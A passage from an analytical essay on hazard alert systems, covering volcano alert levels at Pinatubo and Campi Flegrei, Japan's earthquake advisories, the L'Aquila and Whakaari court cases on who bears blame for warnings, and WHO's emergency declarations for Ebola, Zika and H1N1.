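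In July 1992 lava began to build a dome in the new crater. This was technically an eruption, so PHIVOLCS declared level 5, although it did not extend the evacuation zone beyond 10 kilometres. One town council, remembering what level 5 had meant the year before, ordered people out of villages up to 20 kilometres away. The level stayed at 5 for months while residents could see no eruption, and Punongbayan and colleagues believe the scientists lost some of the trust they had won as a result. In December PHIVOLCS reserved level 5 for large explosive eruptions and replaced "24 hours" with "hours to days".

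### How often the levels rise in time

Pinatubo is a famous success, so it is a poor guide to how well alert ladders usually work. Winson and colleagues looked for every eruption from 1990 to 2013 at volcanoes that already had alert levels and a continuous record of them, and found 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes. They compared the alert level in the 30 days before each eruption with what followed.

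| What happened to the alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: it never rose | 75 | 39 percent |
| Too late: it rose only after the eruption began | 76 | 39 percent |
| Premature: it rose, but fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3 percent |
| Almost: it rose beforehand, but not high enough | 28 | 14 percent |
| Timely: it rose in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5 percent |

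Observatories anticipated 38 of the 194 eruptions, or 19 percent, if "almost" and "timely" both count as successes. A third of all the alerts they issued, or about 59, were for episodes that ended without an eruption.

Winson and colleagues also give a much higher success rate, 55 percent. They count the 59 alerts without an eruption as correct, which raises the successes from 38 to 97. They also divide by the 178 alerts issued instead of the 194 eruptions, which excludes the 75 missed eruptions. Including those would lower the rate to 38 percent (97 out of 253).

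Whether the 59 alerts were correct depends on what an alert level is for. If it describes the volcano's current state, the alerts appear correct, because the observatories' reports suggest that the volcanoes were restless. But the same alerts were false alarms if families have to leave home when the level rises. Observatories also raised the level before an eruption 43 times, including the five premature cases, so 59 of the 102 early alerts, or 58 percent, were false as eruption warnings.

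Nobody counted the episodes in which a volcano showed unrest, the observatory did not raise the alert level and no eruption followed. Without that count, nobody can calculate a false-positive rate. In the invented table of 100 episodes, these are the 72 quiet episodes without a warning. The figures also do not show how many of the missed eruptions hurt anyone. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 were small, and some small steam explosions give no detectable sign beforehand. Italy and Iceland are missing from the data because they did not publish their alert levels or the researchers could not obtain them.

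Observatories did better when eruptions produced more detectable signals or when volcanoes had more monitoring equipment. They anticipated about 30 percent of the larger eruptions. At volcanoes with blocked vents, where rising magma has to break rock, they anticipated 29 percent of eruptions, compared with 15 percent at volcanoes with open vents. The share rose from 14 percent at volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers to 43 percent at those with three or four plus instruments that measure ground movement or gas. The better-equipped volcanoes may also have had more staff, which could explain part of the difference.

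Because premature alerts were so rare, Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise levels freely, even when they are very unsure. This is good advice where a higher level only makes officials pay attention. But where it triggers an evacuation, each of the 59 alerts without an eruption could have been expensive, so observatories also need to weigh that cost.

### Who should decide the level?

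Until 2006, American volcano observatories used alert ladders designed for their own volcanoes. The US Geological Survey (USGS) then replaced these with a national standard, with four alert levels for people on the ground, from "normal" to "warning", and four colours for aircraft. In *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, Fearnley (2011) found that the five USGS observatories applied the standard in different ways, and that scientists considered social and environmental risks as well as volcanic activity when they changed a level.

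People who use the same alert ladder can still interpret its levels differently. An orange code can mean that a volcano may soon erupt or that it is already erupting with little ash. One pilot, used to Alaska, where orange means that ash may be on its way, flew to Hawaii while Kīlauea was at orange. He expected a diversion or an ash advisory but got neither, because Kīlauea was erupting with so little ash that only low flights close to the volcano had to avoid it.

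Papale, an Italian volcanologist, objects to alert levels more generally. He argues that a volcano changes continuously, so the divisions between levels are not scientific facts and matter only because people act on them. A scientist who raises the level therefore makes a decision for society without a mandate. Criteria such as "elevated" or "moderate" unrest also leave so much room for judgement that scientists inevitably think about the consequences. Papale wants scientists to publish probabilities with their uncertainties and let officials decide which probability triggers which measure. Officials could still call those thresholds alert levels. He accepts the present ladders for aircraft, which can divert cheaply, and for thinly populated areas.

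Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists cannot confine themselves to science when they advise people who have to act. They draw on 93 interviews with observatory staff and the people who rely on them, such as emergency managers and aviation officials. Most saw the level as a prompt for busy people to read the bulletin or make a call. Users wanted to know how urgent the situation was, while scientists thought they were describing the volcano. One forest service official complained that staff had spent time on the wording of a statement when he only needed a call saying that something had changed. Fearnley and Beaven recommend regular meetings and jointly written plans, so that both sides know what a level will mean at a particular volcano.

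The two sides agree that scientists consider more than science when they set an alert level. Papale wants them to stop, while Fearnley and Beaven want them to do it openly. Fearnley and Beaven's interviews show convincingly how people use the levels, but not whether more dialogue leads to better evacuations. Papale's proposal fits the cost-loss rule well, but its weakness is the quality of the probabilities. The 3 percent estimate at Pinatubo could have meant anything from 0.3 to 30 percent, a range that includes all the evacuation thresholds calculated for Auckland and Vesuvius.

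Simple steps are also easy to communicate. At Pinatubo, hundreds of officials had to act, in three provinces with different languages, and a number from one to five could reach them all by radio. A ladder can stay this simple and still separate forecasting from deciding what to do, if scientists publish their probability and officials announce in advance which measures they will take at each level. Potter and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone with a decision to make, such as whether to evacuate, work out which measurements and lead times matter for it rather than simply wait for the level to change.

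### Japan's one-week earthquake advisories

Japan has gone further in setting rules in advance for very large earthquakes off its coasts. When an earthquake of at least magnitude 7 strikes in certain zones, the Japan Meteorological Agency can issue an advisory that a larger one has become more likely. The government has already decided what it will then ask people to do, and the request lapses after a week unless something else happens.

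The agency first used the system for the Nankai Trough, which runs along the Pacific coast of south-western Japan, on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu that afternoon. Experts met, and the agency issued the advisory within about three hours. It put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more within a week at one in several hundred. This figure came from a count of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more around the world between 1904 and 2014, six of which were followed within seven days by a nearby earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more. The official long-term estimate for the Nankai Trough at the time, 70 to 80 percent in 30 years, implies about one in 1,000 in an ordinary week, so the probability gain was only four or five.

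An evacuation would have been hard to justify at such a low probability. The government asked people to go on with their lives but to check their emergency supplies and escape routes, secure their furniture and be ready to leave at once. Under the plan, if an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more broke only part of the trough, people who could not outrun a tsunami would have to leave for a week.

Many people did more than the government had asked. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, some shops ran out of bottled water, and bullet trains slowed down on part of their route. The resort of Shirahama closed its beaches at the height of the summer season, while other resorts under the same advisory kept theirs open. No great earthquake came, and the government lifted its request on 15 August. In January 2025 experts reviewed another earthquake off Kyushu, but it was below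 magnitude 7 and the agency issued no advisory.

A similar scheme covers the northern Pacific coast, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake preceded the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011 by two days. The agency issued its first advisory there early on 9 December 2025, a few hours after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. The advisory covered 182 municipalities from Hokkaido to Chiba, near Tokyo, and the agency put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week at about one in 100. The government again did not ask people to evacuate, but advised them to sleep in clothes they could flee in, with an emergency bag beside them. Another strong earthquake struck on 12 December, but none came near magnitude 8, and the advisory ended after a week.

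These advisories avoid much of the dispute over volcano alerts. The trigger is the earthquake's magnitude, which seismologists can measure within hours without having to decide whether the public should worry. The advisories also end on a fixed date, so officials do not have to prove that the danger has passed. The one-week limit reflects how the risk falls with time after an earthquake, but it is partly a judgement about how long people can stay on guard, since a great earthquake can still come on the eighth day. The same limit would suit volcanic unrest badly, because unrest does not decline so regularly.

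### Fourteen years at yellow

Campi Flegrei has been at yellow alert since December 2012. Since then, the unrest has grown from slow uplift and small earthquakes to the magnitude 4.7 shock of July 2026. Under the national plan, orange allows for the "pre-alarm" phase, in which the authorities evacuate hospitals and prisons and residents may leave if they wish. Red allows for the "alarm" phase, the 72-hour evacuation.

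In autumn 2023, the government's expert commission reported stronger evidence that magma was involved in the unrest, and the civil protection minister, Nello Musumeci, said the alert level could rise to orange. It stayed at yellow. The main argument against raising it is that the Osservatorio Vesuviano still sees no sign of a significant change in the short term. An orange alert could also last for months or years and would do great harm to the local economy. The present danger comes from earthquakes, for which the government has a separate plan, so a higher eruption alert would not make a weak building in Pozzuoli any safer.

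The main argument for orange is that hospital patients need an early start. A level that stays the same for 14 years also becomes less useful as a warning. American emergency managers told Fearnley and Beaven that people stop noticing a warning that never changes. Yellow now covers such a wide range of unrest that residents learn little from it about whether this month is more dangerous than the last.

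Papale most wants probabilities for places like Naples and its surroundings. Scientists tried this in a February 2014 exercise at Campi Flegrei, in which one group invented the volcano's behaviour and another calculated each day the probability of an eruption within a week. Publishing these probabilities would show changes that the alert colour hides. Officials could then set a lower threshold for hospitals without moving half a million people closer to an evacuation.

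The plan also assumes that a red alert will come at least 72 hours before an eruption. At Pinatubo, the first large explosion came about three days after scientists declared level 5, and they declared it that early only because observers had mistaken one kind of ash cloud for another.

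## Dividing advice, decision and blame

If a red alert at Campi Flegrei came too late, Italians would ask whether to blame the scientists who read the instruments, the commission that interpreted the readings or the officials who chose the alert level. Italian courts faced a similar question after the L'Aquila earthquake of 6 April 2009. In 2012 a judge sentenced six experts and one official to prison over what residents had heard in the week before the earthquake. Higher courts later cleared the experts and upheld the official's conviction.

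### The week before the earthquake

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, since 2008, and they became more frequent in early 2009. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local amateur, measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and said a strong earthquake was close. Geologists considered his method unsound, but his predictions alarmed people who were already anxious.

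On the afternoon of 30 March, a magnitude 4.1 shock struck, the strongest so far. The regional civil protection office announced the same day that it expected no more shocks, which nobody could have known. The national Civil Protection Department, worried about panic, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for 31 March. Its stated aim was to give residents all the information scientists had. But Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, Bertolaso assolto dall'accusa di omicidio colposo* quotes a tapped phone call in which the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting to a regional official as a "media operation" to reassure people.

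Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head for technical operations, recorded a television interview a few hours before the experts met, and it aired after the meeting, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. In it, he called the tremors normal for the area and said scientists had told him "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy".

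Most experts reject the idea that small earthquakes make a large one less likely by releasing energy. Each unit of magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. Small earthquakes also make a larger one more likely for a while.

The experts were more careful. The indictment, reproduced in Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012), quotes them as saying that a strong shock like the one of 1703 was improbable in the short term, though they could not rule it out, and that they saw no reason to treat a series of small shocks as a precursor of a strong one. Giulio Selvaggi, who directed the national earthquake centre, later said he had shown a map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard. At the press conference afterwards, De Bernardinis did not correct what he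 had said in the interview.

Many families in L'Aquila traditionally went outside after a strong tremor in case a stronger one followed. Two strong tremors came on the night of 5 April, at 10:48 pm and 12:39 am. Neither was stronger than the one on 30 March, and some people who would normally have gone out stayed indoors. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 am, killing 309 people and injuring about 1,600.

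### What the prosecutors had to prove

The prosecutors accused the seven of analysing the risk superficially and of giving residents incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information, which persuaded some of those residents to stay indoors. Many people believed the charge was failing to predict an earthquake, but the prosecutors never alleged that, as Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, pointed out.

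The charge was manslaughter, so the prosecutors also had to show that this conduct had caused deaths. They argued that the authorities' reassurances had led residents to stay at home, where they died when the buildings collapsed. Italian lawyers call this kind of influence on another person's decision psychological causation. The defence replied that adults decide freely whether to leave their homes, so each victim's own choice had broken the chain of causation.

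The indictment named only 37 of the dead and five of the injured, because the prosecutors thought they could prove a link to the official message only for them. By the time of the appeal, the case concerned 29 deaths. For each victim, the courts asked whether the message had reassured the person and led them to stay indoors, and whether someone who had gone out would still have been outside when the earthquake struck. Nearly three hours passed between the last strong tremor and the earthquake, so anyone who had gone out but returned to bed at 2 am would have been in just as much danger as someone who had never left.

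| Date | Court | Six experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2012 | Trial court, L'Aquila | Six years in prison each | Six years in prison |
| 10 November 2014 | Court of Appeal, L'Aquila | Acquitted | Two years, suspended, for 13 deaths |
| 20 November 2015 | Court of Cassation, Rome | Acquittals confirmed | Conviction confirmed |

### Why the courts disagreed

The trial judge, Marco Billi, accepted that nobody can predict the date, place or size of an earthquake. But he held that the seven could assess the risk, that the law required them to, and that they had done it badly. He treated them as one body with shared knowledge and responsibility. In his 943-page explanation, he wrote that they had taken part in Bertolaso's media operation in a "conscious and uncritical" way, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. He sentenced each of them to two years more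 than the prosecutor had requested.

Seismologists can forecast an earthquake's probability even though they cannot predict the earthquake itself. Legal scholars overlooked this difference when they objected that nobody can foresee the damage from an unforeseeable event. It is much harder to answer their objection that Billi appointed no independent experts to establish what a competent seismologist would have concluded on 31 March. One critic whom Crispi quotes called the case a "trial of science without science". Without that expert evidence, Billi could not show that the seven should have said anything different.

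The appeal judges considered the experts' conclusions separately from what residents heard. They found that the meeting had not been a formal session of the Major Risks Commission, the government's advisory body on disasters, so each participant was answerable only for his own words. They saw no evidence that a better scientific assessment had been possible at the time, and they found nothing unduly reassuring in the experts' assessment. The Civil Protection Department, not the commission, was responsible for informing the public.

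This is why De Bernardinis's case ended differently. He attended the meeting as an official with an operational role, and he had given the interview on his own initiative. In it he presented a false theory as the scientific community's view.

The appeal judges also changed the argument about causation. Billi had relied on a theory from social psychology, presented by an anthropologist for the prosecution, about how authoritative information shapes a community's understanding of danger. The appeal judges refused to accept the theory as a scientific law because nobody had properly tested it. They relied instead on common experience, which suggests that people tend to trust public authorities who claim scientific backing. They then checked that generalisation against the testimony about each victim, including whether the person used to go outside after tremors, had heard De Bernardinis's words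 and had changed their behaviour because of them. They convicted De Bernardinis over 13 deaths and acquitted him over the other 16.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, accepted this reasoning. It rejected the appeals of both the prosecution and the victims' families, according to INGV, the national institute of geophysics and volcanology. The method is fairer to defendants than assuming that everyone who heard the interview relied on it. But it depends on relatives and friends remembering why someone who died in the disaster had decided to stay indoors. Even sincere testimony can be affected by what happened afterwards.

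### Bertolaso and the civil cases

Bertolaso faced a separate trial. Prosecutors asked twice to drop the case, but victims' families objected, and the prosecutor general took it over and sought three years in prison. In September 2016 a judge acquitted him, although he had been the driving force behind the meeting, according to AGI (2016). His deputy, who had given the public the reassurance Bertolaso wanted the meeting to provide, was not cleared.

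Families also sued for compensation. In October 2022 a civil court assigned 40 percent of the blame for one building's collapse to the builder, 15 percent each to two ministries that had failed to supervise the construction properly, and 30 percent to the victims, who had stayed inside (ANSA, *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling blames victims*, 2022).

In July 2024 the Court of Appeal in L'Aquila upheld a 2022 ruling that cleared the prime minister's office of responsibility for the deaths of seven students. Their families received nothing because of the students' "incautious conduct", according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*. ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024) calls the question of fault moot because experts had played down fears of a disaster.

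The civil and criminal rulings are consistent if the students, unlike the 13 victims in De Bernardinis's case, had not relied on what he said. But a resident could reasonably conclude that courts may blame people both for trusting the authorities and for failing to protect themselves.

### Punishing uncertainty or enforcing a duty?

Many scientists thought Billi had punished the experts for being uncertain. A *Nature* editorial, quoted by Motherboard, called the verdict "perverse" and the sentence "ludicrous". The lawyer for Franco Barberi, the commission's vice-president, said Barberi never understood why he was on trial for a scientific opinion that everyone recognised as correct.

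Others thought the case enforced a duty to inform. The case note *Victims of the earthquake v. Barberi et al* stresses that the meeting was meant to give serious information to people frightened by three months of tremors. On this reading, the experts knew that residents were waiting for their conclusions and should have made sure residents heard them correctly. Romolo Como, who led the prosecution at the appeal, called it "simplistic" to hold De Bernardinis and his department responsible for all public communication. *Historical decision or dangerous precedent* (2014) applies both descriptions in its title to the 2012 judgment.

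The first reading is wrong about the charge but right about the main fault in Billi's reasoning, which is that he convicted people for their analysis without establishing what a sound analysis would have concluded. The second is convincing for De Bernardinis, whose statement was false and encouraged people to give up a sensible precaution. It is harder to apply to the experts, who did not invent the energy theory. But critics of the acquittals point out that Barberi raised it at the meeting and none of the others rejected it. At the press conference, De Bernardinis said he expected no increase in magnitude, and the experts sitting with him did not contradict him.

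The appeal judges were also generous in assessing the science. "Improbable" was a fair description of the risk, but residents who heard that small shocks were not a precursor would not have guessed that the swarm had raised the risk about a hundredfold. That figure was calculated later, but the experts could still have said that the danger was higher than usual by an unknown amount.

Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the appeal's outcome was appropriate because the scientists' analysis was technically correct. But she did not think it vindicated the way seismologists work. She thought they also need to take responsibility for how others communicate their findings.

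### Silence and over-warning

Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Scientific American that the threat of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion". Fear of blame might make advisers say less or officials warn too often.

The legal scholar Domenico Notaro is more worried about excessive caution. In a round table on the Court of Cassation's L'Aquila judgment, *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), he argues that judges have loosened the idea of a foreseeable event. If even unconfirmed hypotheses can make an event foreseeable, he argues, officials will take extreme precautions without knowing whether they work. In a 2010 ruling on the 1998 mudslides in the town of Sarno, the court had expected officials to allow for the most destructive possible outcome. It retreated from that standard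 in the L'Aquila judgment, which Notaro welcomes, though he doubts that the retreat is enough.

Another contributor to the round table points out that such a standard could force authorities to keep the public permanently tense, because they would always have to prompt people to protect themselves. People would then hear so many warnings that they would learn little from any one of them.

These arguments are about incentives and don't measure what Italian authorities did afterwards. Researchers could measure that by comparing how often officials issued warnings and reassurances during similar swarms before and after 2012. They would also have to separate the effect of the trial from that of the earthquake, since officials who had seen 309 people die might have become more cautious even if nobody had prosecuted their colleagues.

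The government's decision to keep Campi Flegrei at yellow alert in 2023 is slight evidence against a general tendency to over-warn, and the observatory's weekly bulletins show that its scientists have not gone silent. But one volcano cannot settle the question, especially one where a higher alert would be so disruptive.

The final L'Aquila verdict gives advisers more reason to stay silent than to exaggerate. The courts convicted De Bernardinis for a false reassurance and acquitted experts who had let it stand. A cautious scientist could conclude that the safest course is to give officials a correct opinion in private and avoid the press conference. Officials, however, have to say something, and after that conviction they may see a needless warning as less risky for themselves than a mistaken reassurance.

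### Ontake: when setting the level is the decision

In January 2017, the families of five hikers killed in the 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan sued the state for ¥140 million. The Japan Meteorological Agency had left the volcano at alert level 1. The families argued that it should have raised the alert to level 2, which would have put the area near the crater off limits. The Japan Times (2017) noted that lawsuits in Japan rarely focus on the agency's responsibility for forecasting eruptions.

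The volcano erupted at 11:52 am on Saturday, 27 September 2014. The agency raised the alert to level 3 at 12:36 pm, 44 minutes later, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan. The eruption killed 58 people and left five missing.

The case grew to 32 plaintiffs, who demanded ¥376 million from the central and Nagano prefectural governments. In July 2022 a lower court found that agency officials had breached their duty of care but dismissed the claim. In October 2024 the Tokyo High Court upheld the dismissal and overturned the finding of a breach, as Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* reports. The families then appealed to the Supreme Court.

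Under Japan's system, the scientists who set the alert level cannot easily argue that they only gave advice, because the agency in effect left the summit open by leaving the level at 1. This also simplifies one part of the argument about causation. At L'Aquila the courts had to work out what each victim had believed, whereas a closed path keeps hikers away whatever they believe. But a claimant still has to show that careful officials would have raised the level early enough to clear the summit.

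### Whakaari: when nobody clearly decides

In New Zealand, GNS Science sets the alert level but leaves decisions about access to others. Whakaari, or White Island, is a privately owned volcano off the North Island, and tour companies used to take visitors there. It erupted in December 2019 with tourists on it, killing 22 people and injuring 25. The alert level at the time was 2, for "moderate to heightened volcanic unrest". According to The Nightly's *Whakaari*, survivors testified that they had heard about the risks and signed waivers, but had also heard there was "nothing to worry about".

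The workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, charged the island's owners, tour companies and other organisations. Six parties pleaded guilty, courts dismissed the cases against six others, and only the company that owned the island went to trial, according to The Daily Aus' *Whakaari White Island tour company has conviction overturned*. Five tour companies had to pay a total of about 1.6 million Australian dollars in fines and 4.8 million in reparations.

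GNS Science also received a fine of about 48,000 Australian dollars. The fine was for not formally telling the contractors it hired to take its staff to the island enough about the danger, and had nothing to do with the alert level. The District Court of New Zealand's *WorkSafe NZ v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Ltd* (2024) calls this a systemic failure that affected every such contractor, on 25 trips in 2019 alone. The judge noted that the chance of an eruption on any given day was low, but that anyone on the island during one was very likely to suffer serious harm.

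None of the institute's contractors was on the island when it erupted, but New Zealand's safety law makes it an offence to expose people to a risk even if nobody gets hurt. WorkSafe New Zealand records that Kahu NZ, a helicopter company, pleaded guilty although none of its staff or customers were on the island either.

The owner, Whakaari Management, had licensed the tours. A judge convicted it in 2023, but the High Court overturned the conviction in February 2025. According to Courts of New Zealand's *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025), the company did not manage or control the workplace where the tours took place. The court accepted that the owner had relied on the tour operators to assess the risk and on GNS Science for information, RNZ reported. The convictions of the other six parties stand.

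The judge also found that the operators and others, including GNS Science, had taken a leading role in deciding whether visits went ahead, according to Newstalk ZB's *Owners of Whakaari/White Island Andrew, James and Peter Buttle have company's conviction*. New Zealand's system is supposed to keep scientists out of such decisions. But a tour operator has to decide each morning whether to sail, and may treat an unchanged alert level as permission even if the scientists didn't intend that.

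### Drawing the line between advice and decision

At L'Aquila, separating the people who assessed the danger from the people who wanted to calm the city would have been most useful. Bertolaso had chosen the message before the experts met, and De Bernardinis had already recorded it. A rule could have prevented this by barring officials from describing the scientific position until the experts had signed a written assessment, and by requiring the department to then publish that assessment in full.

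Residents could have learned from such an assessment that a destructive earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, that the greatest danger was in weak buildings, and that going outside after a strong tremor was sensible. The assessment need not have included a recommendation to evacuate. Spending a few hours outdoors was far less disruptive, and many residents were taking that precaution before De Bernardinis reassured them.

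Companies that earned money by taking visitors to Whakaari should not have had so much say in whether to land them there. An official with no stake in the tours could have set and published, in advance, the level of risk at which tours would stop. GNS Science would then have supplied the probability of an eruption without worrying that people might read its alert level as permission to visit.

Separating blame for a faulty procedure from blame for deaths also helps. Notaro argues that criminal law deals badly with failures that build up across an organisation, because a court has to blame individuals for them. The New Zealand approach avoids this by fining the organisation for what it failed to do, whether or not a disaster follows. Regulators can therefore act after a near miss, and judges have less reason to judge the procedure by its outcome. But a fine of 48,000 dollars may not change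 much, and bereaved families may still want a named person to answer for what happened.

A strict split between adviser and decider also depends on an official making the decision. At L'Aquila the authorities ordered no protective measure, so each household had to decide in the middle of the night whether to go outside. The authorities' statements were their only means of protecting people. In that situation, advice to the government is in practice also advice to the public, and experts share responsibility for how it is communicated.

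Advising and deciding are not always separate roles. Mauro Dolce, one of the six acquitted experts, headed the Civil Protection Department's own seismic risk office. Japan's meteorological agency has to combine interpretation and decision because an alert level that restricts access is useful only if someone can change it quickly. Publishing the criteria for each level in advance would at least let a court compare the agency's conduct with its own rules.

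The split fails most clearly when an official misstates the science. Usually only the advisers can spot the mistake, and if their duty ends once they have given their advice, nobody has to correct it. A better rule would oblige them to correct it publicly within hours and protect them from punishment for doing so. At L'Aquila, the meeting took place on 31 March, five days before the night of the earthquake, and a correction that evening would have reached many of the people who later stayed indoors.

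## Declaring an emergency across borders

Italian courts could decide who was to blame for the reassurance at L'Aquila because the experts, officials and victims all lived under Italian law. But an epidemic can begin in one country and kill people in another, whose government has no power to make the first country report the outbreak. The International Health Regulations address this problem by binding 197 states and letting one person, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

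WHO's member states adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, after SARS, a deadly new pneumonia, had spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries. Chinese officials had hidden its extent for months, and the old rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The new rules cover any event that might spread disease across borders, even if nobody knows the cause.

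### What states must report

A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza must always go to WHO. For other events, health officials use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which asks four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

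If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause is both serious and unusual, so a state may have to report it before any laboratory has identified a virus.

Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested the chart by asking the national offices responsible for reporting to assess ten invented events. Experts thought five of the events needed a notification, and typically 82 percent of the offices agreed. For the other five, only about half the offices agreed that no notification was necessary. Offices using the chart therefore identify most of the events they should report but also raise many false alarms. The false alarms are tolerable at this stage because a notification is a small burden, and WHO normally does not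 share it with other states until the danger is clearer.

WHO can also act on news reports or tips from doctors. It must then ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the state refuses help and the risk is great enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows.

### From a notification to a declaration

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. None of these three criteria is numerical, so there is no action threshold like the one researchers calculated for Vesuvius.

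Article 12 of the Regulations gives the decision to the Director-General, who first consults the affected state. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can still declare an emergency after hearing an Emergency Committee, whose advice is not binding. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a roster of experts, and they should include at least one whom the affected state has nominated. That state may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement.

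After a declaration, the Director-General issues non-binding temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports or tracing patients' contacts. They expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and under the Regulations they cannot continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO has not kept to that limit for polio, which has been an emergency since 2014. Its polio committee held its 43rd meeting in October 2025, according to allAfrica.

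States may go further than WHO recommends if their measures are based on scientific evidence and restrict traffic no more than necessary. A state that turns travellers away must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot penalise it.

A declaration therefore works mainly by persuading governments and donors that an outbreak deserves their attention and money, and by giving health ministries an argument to use at home.

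### Six declarations compared

WHO declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024. The table leaves out polio and the 2019 declaration on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

| Emergency and date | Time taken | Evidence at the time | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 25 April 2009 | 7 days after the United States reported its first cases | A new virus in Mexico and the United States; 59 deaths among 854 pneumonia patients in Mexico City | In favour |
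| Ebola in West Africa, 8 August 2014 | 138 days after Guinea reported the outbreak | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths in four countries | In favour, unanimously |
| Zika, 1 February 2016 | About 3 months after Brazil reported a rise in birth defects | More than 4,000 suspected cases of microcephaly in Brazil; the link to Zika unproven | In favour |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | 30 days after the first report from Wuhan | 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries | Divided on 22 and 23 January, in favour a week later |
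| Mpox, 23 July 2022 | About 10 weeks after Britain reported locally acquired cases | More than 16,000 cases in 75 countries; five deaths | No consensus: nine against, six in favour |
| Mpox, 14 August 2024 | About 3 weeks after a new strain reached the DRC's neighbours | More than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths in the DRC that year; about 100 cases of the new strain in four other countries | In favour, unanimously |

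The number of cases explains little about when WHO declared each emergency. It declared one for H1N1 after a few laboratory results, but for Ebola only after more than 900 people had died.

### Ebola in 2014: too late

Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014, and the virus had reached Liberia by the end of the month. In June, Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran many of the treatment centres, described the epidemic as out of control. The World Health Organization's Emergency Committee did not meet until 6 August, after an infected traveller had flown to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities.

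WHO officials had some reason for optimism in the spring. No earlier Ebola outbreak had exceeded 425 cases, and new cases in Guinea fell for several weeks. But internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that they also had other reasons not to declare an emergency. When senior staff discussed a declaration in early June, there were several hundred cases, and they worried that it would anger the affected governments, harm their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca.

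The epidemic infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,300. A panel that WHO appointed under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. Nobody knows how many lives a declaration in June would have saved, since governments and donors responded slowly even after the declaration in August. But the objections in the emails were about the side effects of a declaration, not about whether the outbreak met the definition. The panel proposed an intermediate level of alert, which officials could have used in June with less fear of those side effects.

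### Zika in 2016: acting on a suspicion

Zika, a virus that mosquitoes carry, usually causes a mild rash and fever. In late 2015, doctors in areas of Brazil where Zika had recently spread noticed many babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head that often comes with brain damage. Nobody had proved that the virus was responsible.

The figures were also unreliable. By late January 2016 Brazil had reported about 4,180 suspected cases, but officials had rejected 462 of the 732 they had finished investigating. Publicity had made doctors look harder for small heads, and some of the babies were simply small. Still, the 270 confirmed cases exceeded the total of about 150 that Brazil had usually recorded in a whole year.

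Researchers looking back at a Zika outbreak in French Polynesia in 2013 and 2014 had also found a similar cluster. The committee therefore advised declaring an emergency over the cluster of birth defects and neurological disorders, not over Zika itself. Its chair, David Heymann, later explained that the committee based its decision on what scientists did not know.

The cost-loss rule supports the declaration. WHO asked for faster research, better surveillance, mosquito control and advice for pregnant women, and recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. These measures impose a small burden compared with a lifetime of disability for thousands of children, so even a modest probability that Zika caused microcephaly would have justified them. In April 2016, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that it did, but the declaration would still have been reasonable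 if they had found another cause.

### H1N1 in 2009: the charge of overreaction

In April 2009, laboratories found the same new influenza virus in patients in Mexico and the United States. The 59 deaths among 854 pneumonia patients in Mexico City looked alarming, but this count left out people who were only mildly ill, and the true death rate turned out to be far lower.

Most of the later criticism concerned a separate decision. On 11 June, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, moved to phase 6, the highest on the six-phase scale WHO then used for influenza pandemics. The phases measured how widely a virus had spread, not how severe it was. Some governments had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic, so the move to phase 6 led to very large purchases. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people.

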